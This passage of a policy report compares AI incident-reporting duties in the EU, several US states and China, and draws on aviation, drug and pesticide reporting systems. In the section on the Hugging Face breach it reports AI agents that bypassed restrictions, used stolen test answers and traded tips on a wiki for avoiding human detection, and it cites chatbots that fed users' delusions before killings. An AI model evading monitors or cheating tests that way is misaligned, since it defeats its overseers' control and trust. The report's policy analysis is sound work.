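| Who knew first? | Relatives saw his decline, but his son found the ChatGPT videos only afterwards | OpenAI knew of the violent chats; police knew of her mental health problems | People who saw the images on X | Unclear; his mother made the case public |
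| What did the developer hold? | The conversations | A flagged account and a second one it had missed | Prompts and images, but no complete count | The conversations |
| What reached an authority, and when? | No known report by OpenAI; lawsuits from December 2025 | OpenAI contacted police after the shooting | Ofcom questioned X on 5 January 2026 | No known report by OpenAI; a later lawsuit |
| Would the EU duties have required a report? | Probably, within 10 days | Not in June 2025; probably within 10 days once OpenAI linked its model to the deaths | Probably, within 15 days, if Article 55 covers the image model | Probably, within 10 days |

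The deadlines start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so the second row of the table is as important as the last. In the Adams case, a duty to report would have had no effect until somebody told OpenAI about the videos or its staff found them.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

A lawsuit can supply much of the information an incident report needs. The complaint usually names the victim, gives dates and quotes the chatbot. It also makes it hard for the developer to claim it didn't know of the incident. Unlike reports to the AI Office, complaints are often public, so other families and researchers can read them.

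Lawsuits are also slow and one-sided. A plaintiff's lawyer chooses the worst messages and has no reason to quote those in which the chatbot urged the user to see a doctor. OpenAI could correct a misleading selection by releasing the rest of the conversation, but that would expose a dead person's private life. An AI Office investigator who could read the whole conversation in confidence would be better able to judge what happened than anyone relying on either side's public statements.

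Counting lawsuits is a poor way to count incidents. Adams's death led to two, one for each estate, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting has led to several. Many serious incidents will never lead to a lawsuit, because relatives do not know about the chatbot, cannot obtain the conversations or do not want a public trial. Families are also probably more likely to sue if they find a law firm with experience of such cases. Jay Edelson, the main lawyer for Adams's estate, also represents the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, according to NewsX.

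New lawsuits can still reveal a pattern. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. As in the Adams case, the chatbot allegedly encouraged a false belief about a close relative.

### What a few publicised cases cannot show about frequency

These cases show that a developer can have relevant evidence before such harm becomes public. They can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause such harm, because journalists choose shocking cases and a chatbot's involvement can become known only if somebody finds the conversations.

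Some killers will also have used a chatbot by coincidence. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country commit a killing each year and a third of all adults use a chatbot. Even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, about 1,000 of the killers would be users, and some of them would have discussed their anger with it. Newspapers could report such cases every week. To find out whether the chatbot increases the number of killings, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or compare the periods before and after a change in the model.

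The known cases could just as easily lead people to underestimate the harm. If relatives discover only one in 50 of the conversations that contributed to an attack, four known cases would represent 200 in total. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the small number of publicised cases does not prove that the harm is rare.

Outsiders could estimate a rate only for Grok, because so many of its images were public. Nobody outside OpenAI can draw a similar sample of private ChatGPT conversations. AI Forensics, a non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, over half contained people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. By 13 and 14 January, the share with minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10%.

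## Do laws outside the EU reach further?

The main American laws on advanced AI are narrower than the EU duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report certain incidents to a state agency, but they would probably not have required a report on Suzanne Adams, Tumbler Ridge, the Grok images or Austin Gordon. China's rules cover many more kinds of harm and require companies to answer complaints from the public, although the rules also serve censorship.

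### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. They require reports of "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds.

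| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

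The victims do not have to be users, and one injured bystander is enough for the first and third kinds. But none of the laws defines "loss of control", and the phrase does not fit a chatbot that agrees with a man's suspicions very well.

The second kind requires both the casualty figure and one of three actions by the model. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a man shot 60 people with a rifle after a chatbot helped him plan the attack, the developer would probably not have to report it, because a person committed the murders and a rifle is not one of the listed weapons. Under the EU's Code of Practice, one death would be enough to require a report.

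The known cases fail for similar reasons. Soelberg and the Tumbler Ridge shooter did the killing themselves, a sexualised image is not a bodily injury, and nobody has alleged that OpenAI lost control of the model that talked to Austin Gordon.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. That wording is clearer than the Code's about when the period starts.

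If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This duty would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, which do not include a user's violent conversations.

The other differences come from the California text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

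| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
| Developers report to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
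| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Only California's law is therefore in force in December 2026. The fines in all three states apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company has to report but does not risk these fines if it fails to. For the largest companies, the fines are far lower than those possible under the AI Act.

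Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). From 2028, auditors will check whether large developers follow their own published frameworks, which must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. An auditor might notice that a company never reads messages from outsiders, though the law does not specifically tell auditors to look for this.

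### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws but has not displaced SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

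Congress could change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. As first written, it could have stopped California from lowering its threshold to a single death. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the federal one should survive. She had not released the full text by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

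US states are still preparing new laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies report incidents, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He opposes a proposal to block state rules for three years, arguing that AI changes too quickly.

#### The White House accord

The closest thing to a national scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes no duty to report incidents to the government or to tell the people harmed. Under the accord,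 problems go to the board committee, which must ensure the company fixes them.

Non-users could still benefit from the first layer, because the companies are to ensure that their models do not break into other people's systems. Hugging Face would have avoided an intrusion earlier in the year if OpenAI had done this. The companies agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it morally binding, victims cannot enforce it.

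### Why the Hugging Face breach was arguably not reportable

In their July 2026 article, Arnold and Llerena applied the shared definition to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it to any of the three states. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so deception was the only one of the four kinds of incident that could apply.

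The deception category applies only when all of its several elements are present. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether they had tried to hide what they did.

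The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure the agents' skill at hacking in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

The last element, which they considered the hardest, is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hacking skill makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities, and a break-in that hurt nobody falls far short of 50 casualties.

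The German wiki incident, which became public only after their article, is a stronger case on the first element because OpenAI's agents used the site to exchange tips for avoiding human detection. It is weaker on the last element because posting thousands of messages on a neglected website is little evidence of a risk of mass casualties, unless the evasion itself shows that a developer could lose control of more dangerous agents.

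Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone investigates it. Reporting is supposed to start that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the answers first.

They propose that developers report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. More generally, the duty should cover whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and safety or security failures. It should include models that a company uses only internally, since these are often the most capable and may have fewer safeguards.

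Another weakness is how little developers must report. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to demand details and investigate, for instance to learn how long a developer took to notice a breach and warn those affected. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the incident.

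New York's amended law already adopts part of this. It lets the new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happens after an incident. The office could use this power to require developers to report who was harmed and whether they told the victims, which none of the three laws now requires. It probably could not use this power to redefine "critical safety incident".

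These proposals would do more for a company attacked by an AI agent than for the relatives of a disturbed user. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion displays no new ability. Its agreement might count as a safety failure, but only if the rules were broad enough to cover ordinary conversations.

### The case for a high threshold

The state laws were meant to be narrow. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 called it a "light-touch" approach. That draft set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths, so the final threshold of 50 casualties is stricter for developers. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI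 Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced it with a text modelled on California's.

There are good reasons to keep reporting duties somewhat narrow. An emergency agency prepares for disasters and has no particular skill in investigating why one person attacked another. If it received thousands of reports about individual crimes, it might overlook a report of a stolen model. The police and the courts already deal with assaults, but authorities may never learn that a model deceived its developer inside a laboratory. Companies also need to know in advance what they have to report, especially if they can be fined for getting it wrong.

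Cost is a less convincing reason here. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. But few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the three states use the same definition. A developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

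The argument about hidden events also counts against the casualty threshold. Arnold and Llerena point out that if an AI-assisted attack killed 51 people, the government would hear of it without a report from the developer. But after a single killing, the police may not know that the killer had spent months talking to a chatbot. A state could keep its short deadline for catastrophes and ask developers for a simple report of deaths and serious injuries every three months. The same developers already have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use about that often.

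### California's channel for the public

SB 53 gives non-users an official place to report an incident, which the EU has not done. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. The law does not require the person reporting to be a customer, a victim or a resident of California. New York and Illinois must set up similar channels.

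The form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. An ordinary person can provide the date and description, but almost no one outside the company could tell whether the incident was associated with internal use.

If the woman whose brother attacked her in Ghent had lived in Sacramento, she could have submitted a report to Cal OES and described her photographs of the conversation. But she would have struggled to explain why the attack qualified, because it probably would not have. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The Legislature did not give her a right to an acknowledgement or a decision, or require Cal OES to ask the developer about her brother's account.

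A website owner might have more success. The agents' posts on the German wiki were evidence of possible deception, the only category that does not require an injury, so the moderators could have sent them to the California authorities in June. It is unclear whether anybody would have read them.

Cal OES does not appear to have published any figures on the reports it has received. From 2027 it must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information. According to CalMatters (2025), the summary will cover incidents reported by the public as well as by developers, but nobody can obtain the reports themselves through a public records request. The summary needs to include only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If Cal OES left every public report unread, the first summary could show no incidents from the public, and readers might conclude that there had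 been none.

A less noticed provision, which may be more useful to the woman in Sacramento, requires developers to publish a way for any "natural person" to communicate with them whenever they release a new frontier model. Developers do not have to reply, but this duty is more definite than the Code's commitment to "facilitate" reports, because people can check whether a developer has published a contact point.

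### Companion chatbots and crisis referrals

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It has no computing threshold, so it also covers small companion apps that don't have to report incidents under the AI Act. Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service.

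From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information about users. The office will publish the data on its website, which makes this the most open of the American schemes.

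The referral count covers only users, because a referral is a message the chatbot shows to the person typing. If a man tells his companion app that his mother is poisoning him but never mentions suicide, the app has no reason to refer him, and the count stays the same even if he then kills her. The count also leaves out what happened after a referral. A company whose referrals double may have more users in distress, or it may have become better at recognising them.

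SB 243 may reach non-users through the courts instead. It lets a person who suffers an injury from an operator's violation of the law sue for damages, and it does not say that this person must be a user. A mother whose son died after a chatbot failed to follow its operator's suicide protocol could try to sue under this provision. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on their frontier AI laws.

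An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would combine the two approaches. As introduced, it would have the attorney general accept reports from the public of safety incidents involving chatbots, and it would apply to large chatbot providers as well as frontier model developers. Covering chatbot providers seems to suit relatives better, since they know which chatbot somebody used but not how much computing went into the model.

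### China's complaint rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China to provide a convenient way to complain, publish how it handles complaints and how long it takes, and tell people the result. The measures refer to complaints from the public, so a schoolgirl shown in a generated nude image can complain even if she has never used the service.

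China's rules also cover harm that Article 3(49) of the AI Act leaves out. They require providers and users to respect other people's reputation, likeness and privacy, and not to endanger their physical or mental health. If a chatbot falsely called a man a convicted fraudster, he would have a clear basis for a complaint in China, but in the EU the false claim would usually not be a serious incident.

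Companies must report to the authorities in two situations. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it. If they discover that a user is doing something illegal with the service, they must keep the records, report the matter and act against the user, for example by suspending the account. Those records would help a victim of stalking, whose evidence may otherwise disappear. The measures set no minimum severity, and they require prompt action without specifying a number of days.

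However, illegal content in China includes much political speech. A rule that makes a company report a stalker can also make it report a critic of the government, and the user has little protection in either case. Other countries could adopt the complaint procedure, with its published response time and an answer to each complaint, without the broad duty to report users to the police.

### The regimes compared

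The table compares the duties as they stand in December 2026, including those that start later. The EU entries are for a developer that has signed the Code.

| Regime | Who reports | Which harm | Can non-users report? | Deadline | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health or property, rights infringements, infrastructure disruption, serious cyber breaches | To the developer; the AI Office has no ordinary incident channel for them | 2 to 15 days | No |
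| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Yes, but the state need not review the report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only a yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The same as California | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only a yearly anonymous summary, from 2028 |
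| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The same as California | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only a yearly anonymous summary, by 2029 |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None as such; they count crisis referrals | No, but an injured person may be able to sue | Yearly, from July 2027 | Yes |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content and illegal use | Yes, to the provider, which must answer | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | No general publication; the person who complained learns the result |

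## What do older reporting systems show about reports from people other than customers?

Reports from outsiders are usually weaker than reports from professionals, but they reveal some incidents that nobody else reports. Aviation, medicine and other older industries have collected both kinds for decades. Many of the outsiders are patients, who use the product, so there is less evidence about reports from non-users.

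### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established systems and sorted the systems by seven design choices drawn from the research literature. The last column of the table applies the same seven choices to the EU duties of a developer that has signed the Code.

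| Design choice | Options | EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties or governments | Developers to the AI Office; non-users mainly to the developer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three |
| Closeness to harm | Hazards, dangerous situations, near misses or actual harm | Actual harm, with near misses as background |
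| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Regulatory action is possible; the AI Office does not publish reports |

In many of these systems, one group files most of the reports and other groups report what it misses. Some regulators therefore run several channels. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of employee. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center instead acts as a single contact point, taking reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwarding each to the right agency. A similar contact point would suit the woman in Ghent whose brother attacked her, because she would not need to know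 which EU channel covers which article of the AI Act.

Wei and Heim looked only at the United States and did not compare the costs of reporting systems with their benefits, so their study is better evidence of how to design such a system than of whether to have one.

### Bird strikes and emergency-room complaints

Wei and Heim cite an estimate by the biologist Richard Dolbeer that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), which Dolbeer co-wrote, the estimate covers only airports certified for passenger service, from 2009 to 2013. The share was 93% for collisions that caused damage, and it is lower at airports for private flying.

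Most of the reports in Dolbeer's study came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic service supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that the FAA also received from other sources. In 2024, airport staff filed 63% of reports and pilots filed 18%. Airport staff sometimes find a dead bird on the runway, which they can report even if the pilot noticed nothing.

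Dolbeer concluded that mandatory reporting was unnecessary because the FAA already received enough reports to follow national trends, according to the trade publication AIN (2015). Following national trends is less demanding than finding out what happened in each case.

The bird data also show that a rise in reports does not always mean a rise in harm. At certified airports, reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, but strikes that caused damage rose by only 4%, and the average weight of the birds fell by 64%. The FAA concludes that people had become better at reporting strikes by small birds, which rarely damage an aircraft. If the AI Office opened a public channel, it should expect a similar rise in reports of minor incidents.

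*Patient safety incident capture resulting from incident reports* (Reznek, Kotkowski and colleagues, 2015) examined all 353 reports that a Massachusetts emergency department received over 18 months. An experienced reviewer closed a report only if it was certain that nothing had gone wrong. A committee of emergency doctors and other staff then voted on whether each remaining report described an incident, and counted near misses as incidents.

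| Who reported | Reports | Reports that revealed an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 211 | 94 | 44.5% |
| Patients and families | 112 | 9 | 8% |
| Hospital risk managers | 24 | 5 | 21% |

The department read about 12 reports from patients and families for each incident it found, compared with just over two from professionals. But it found nine incidents through patients and families, 8% of its total. The researchers recalled very few cases that both professionals and others had reported, so the department would probably have missed most of the nine without the reports from patients and families.

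The 8% may be too low because the committee was judging its own colleagues, which Reznek and colleagues acknowledge is hard to do impartially. They also counted patients and relatives together, so the study does not show what relatives alone contribute.

### Drug side effects

Britain set up its Yellow Card Scheme in the 1960s after doctors linked thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug, to birth defects in children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Drug monitoring has therefore had to deal with harm to people other than the customer from the start.

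Patients, carers, health professionals and drug companies can file a Yellow Card, as *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* explains. The regulator publishes the results for each active ingredient, including the patients' age and sex and the type of person who reported. It warns that a report does not prove that the drug caused the reaction. Since 2012, EU law has required member states to encourage patients to report directly to the regulator, according to *Comparison of Patient Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Systems in Nine Selected Countries*.

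Most side effects still go unreported. According to *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, only about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of others are reported in the UK. Hospitals have the same problem. *Patient safety in primary care* cites one study in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of harmful events, and a Swedish study of 113 malpractice claims over deaths or serious injuries, in which medical officers had reported only 20% of the cases to the national authority. Unlike these health professionals, a chatbot user's neighbour has no training and doesn't know of a channel for reporting harm.

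Patients' reports add information that professionals' reports lack. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review in which 11–35% of the reactions that patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports. According to *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance*, a comparison of 5,180 patients' reports and 20,949 professionals' reports to the Yellow Card Scheme found similar proportions of serious reactions in both groups, but patients described reactions in more detail and listed more per report.

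Lay reports also have typical weaknesses. *Indirect and Direct 65+ Patient Reporting*, which compares reports about anti-inflammatory drugs in older people, found that patients and carers named fewer suspect drugs than professionals did. They more often reported pain, tiredness or a drug that did not work, while professionals more often reported kidney failure and bleeding. Reports from relatives of chatbot users would probably follow the same pattern. A sister can describe in detail how her brother changed over six months, but she is unlikely to know which version of which model he was using.

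### Pesticides and automated vehicles

Pesticides, like chatbots, can harm people who neither bought nor used them. When a farmer sprays a field, the person who falls ill may be a worker or somebody who later eats the crop, and nobody at the manufacturer sees it happen.

US pesticide monitoring draws on farm workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison control centres. Wei and Heim describe how local systems pass information to state systems, which pass it on to national ones. A sick person only has to see a doctor or phone a poison control centre. This is a great advantage over a form on a regulator's website, because people seek medical help even if they don't care about reporting.

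A reporting duty on companies can cover harm to people who aren't customers, as it does for automated vehicles in the US. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, ordered the makers and operators of these vehicles to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Crashes that injure pedestrians count. The order also defined "notice" of a crash to include information from any source, such as a news story, a claim or a lawsuit, even if the crash was only alleged.

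That definition would settle the dispute over the daughter in Porto, who named the killer and quoted the chatbot in her message. Under a similar rule for chatbots, the reporting period would start when her message arrived, whereas under the Code it starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

Precise wording matters because companies exploit gaps in reporting rules. When the same road-safety regulator made unclear demands for documents about defects, carmakers denied that the defects existed or concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report these thefts even when the thief had taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that Wei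 and Heim cite. The same research found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1%, which is some of the better evidence that reporting duties can reduce harm.

### How weak reports become evidence

A single report of a side effect is weak evidence that the drug caused it, because people who take drugs also fall ill for other reasons. Regulators first assess the individual case, and *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* lists what they consider: the patient, the symptoms, when the symptoms began, whether they stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient took it again, and what else could explain them.

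Regulators pool similar reports and use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The same method could work for chatbots. If a public channel received 8,000 reports in a year, 600 of them about chatbot A, regulators could check whether one type of harm made up a larger share of those 600 than of the other 7,400.

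| | Violence against a relative | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| All other chatbots | 74 | 7,326 | 7,400 |

Violence against a relative makes up 30 of 600 reports about chatbot A, or 5%, and 74 of 7,400 reports about the other chatbots, or 1%. Dividing 5% by 1% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. At the other chatbots' rate, the regulator would have expected about six such reports about chatbot A. Chance could affect the ratio, but its 95% confidence interval, about 3.3 to 7.6, is well above 1.

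The calculation does not require knowing how many people use each chatbot. If chatbot A is merely popular, it should attract more reports of every kind, and the ratio should stay near 1. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), without a correction like this, a more harmful AI system looks the same as a more widely used one.

A ratio of 5 still does not mean that chatbot A is five times as dangerous. Suppose a newspaper had reported one killing linked to chatbot A, and 24 readers had then reported their own quarrels as violence. Without those 24 reports, the ratio would be almost exactly 1. The method can also miss a real danger. If every chatbot encouraged violence equally, the share would be the same for all and the ratio would be 1, however many people were hurt.

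So a high ratio is a reason to investigate. For chatbot A, the regulator could contact the 30 people, discard duplicates, and ask the developer for the conversations. It could also check whether the reports began after a particular update.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A patient can usually read the name of a drug on the packet, and a doctor may have a record of the prescription. A crashed car's computer may show whether the automated system was on. Someone harmed by a chatbot user often has no record of which chatbot was involved. The user may have talked to several, any of which may have changed since, and only the user and the developers can see what was said.

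Chatbot cases also have no close equivalent to stopping a drug. If a rash disappears when a patient stops taking a tablet, that is useful evidence that the tablet caused it, but a man who has come to believe that his mother is poisoning him may keep believing it after he closes his account. Illness, alcohol, debt and old family quarrels can all contribute to an attack, and they may also be why he spent so much time with the chatbot.

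The hardest figure to obtain is the number of people exposed. A developer can count its users but not the people its users talk about, write to or accuse. Disproportionality analysis can compare one chatbot with another without this figure, but it does not show how many people in a million are harmed. AI agents add a further difficulty. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the company running one agent would not see what that agent's harmful instructions did to another party's agent.

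### Public databases of AI incidents

Anyone can already submit a case to the AI Incident Database or to AIAAIC, a similar collection. Editors review the submissions and publish the cases free of charge. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that aviation inspired the AI Incident Database, but that both collections rely mainly on news and trade media. Their cases are therefore skewed toward the shocking ones that the media prefer.

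Few people contribute to the AI Incident Database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of its incidents, and that most incidents involved systems from American companies. A private attack in Ghent that no newspaper connects to a chatbot will probably not appear in the database. Entries about misuse can also mislead researchers. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warn against copying the databases' descriptions of a system's purpose, because these often record what the misuser wanted.

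The databases are still useful for finding types of harm that nobody had considered. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often harm occurs, and their editors cannot make a developer hand over a conversation.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contains a draft form with a field for who was affected, with users and non-users as its examples. This would improve the records by letting researchers count the two groups separately. The form also has fields for the model's version and architecture, which hardly any victim could fill in. A public version should let people write "don't know" and leave those details to the developer.

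### Which ideas would carry over?

Of the proposals, an open public channel has the best support from other industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reports of harmful events can reveal new risks without regulators having to list the harms in advance. This matters for chatbots because some of their harms are hard to predict, such as when one presented a blinking printer as proof of a plot.

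A reporting channel alone would not be enough. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a public authority. Companies that build on someone else's model should therefore have to pass serious complaints up the chain, as local pesticide systems do.

Near-miss reports are attractive because near misses are common. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. The best-known near-miss reporting system is in aviation. NASA runs it so that pilots and others don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator, the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. US railways copied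 it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

AI developers seem closer to the railways. Wei and Heim doubt that fierce competitors would volunteer such information, and AI companies have almost no unions to help run a scheme, as unions do in aviation. A mandatory summary would probably work better. Every three months, a developer could report how often its safeguards failed in conversations about hurting a particular person, with a few typical examples. Separate reports on every such conversation would give the AI Office more than it could review.

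Regular summaries could also cover diffuse harm, which falls below the threshold for a serious incident when each case looks small. A developer could test a fixed sample of conversations each year and report how often the model endorsed an unsupported accusation against a named person. The definition and sampling method would have to stay the same each year. Otherwise, as happened with the small birds, a company that got better at spotting the problem would appear to have made it worse.

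Reports from hospitals and police would help most with the worst cases. Police often have an attacker's phone, and a psychiatrist may learn during treatment that a patient relied on a chatbot. A police force could send the AI Office the date, the name of the chatbot and the kind of harm without sending the conversation.

Hospitals would need a comparison group, such as similar patients with other illnesses, because many patients with delusions would use chatbots anyway. Even a large difference in chatbot use between the groups wouldn't show whether chatbots cause delusions or people with delusions seek out chatbots, but it would help researchers decide what to investigate.

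### Cost, noise and privacy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that reporting systems cost money to set up and run, but expects them to cost less than many other forms of regulation. A company pays only when something goes wrong, and the regulator can ask for more documents when the harm is more serious. This argument is good for company reports but weaker for a public channel, because the regulator has to read every message, including the many that describe nothing serious.

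At the emergency room's rate of 8%, a regulator would have to read 10,000 reports to find 800 real incidents. The share for chatbots could easily be lower, since relatives know less about a chatbot than patients know about their own treatment. Regulators in other fields have ways to limit this noise. Britain, for example, asks professionals to report only serious or unexpected reactions to established medicines. A chatbot regulator could likewise ask first whether somebody died, needed hospital treatment or received a threat, and send complaints about rude answers to the developer.

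Some irrelevant reports are worth accepting. A stricter filter in Massachusetts would have saved the committee time, but it would probably have excluded some of the nine incidents that patients and families had found.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because a report about a chatbot may reveal both a user's illness and a victim's address. Drug regulators handle equally sensitive information and mostly publish totals. But drug reports seldom accuse anybody of a crime, as a report about a violent brother would. The regulator would have to keep such reports from other agencies unless someone was in immediate danger, and tell people this before they report. Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons people do not report, according to research that Wei and Heim cite, and it can persist even when the system is anonymous. A sensible default would be to let the regulator know who is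 reporting, so that it can ask questions, but give the developer the name only if the reporter agrees.
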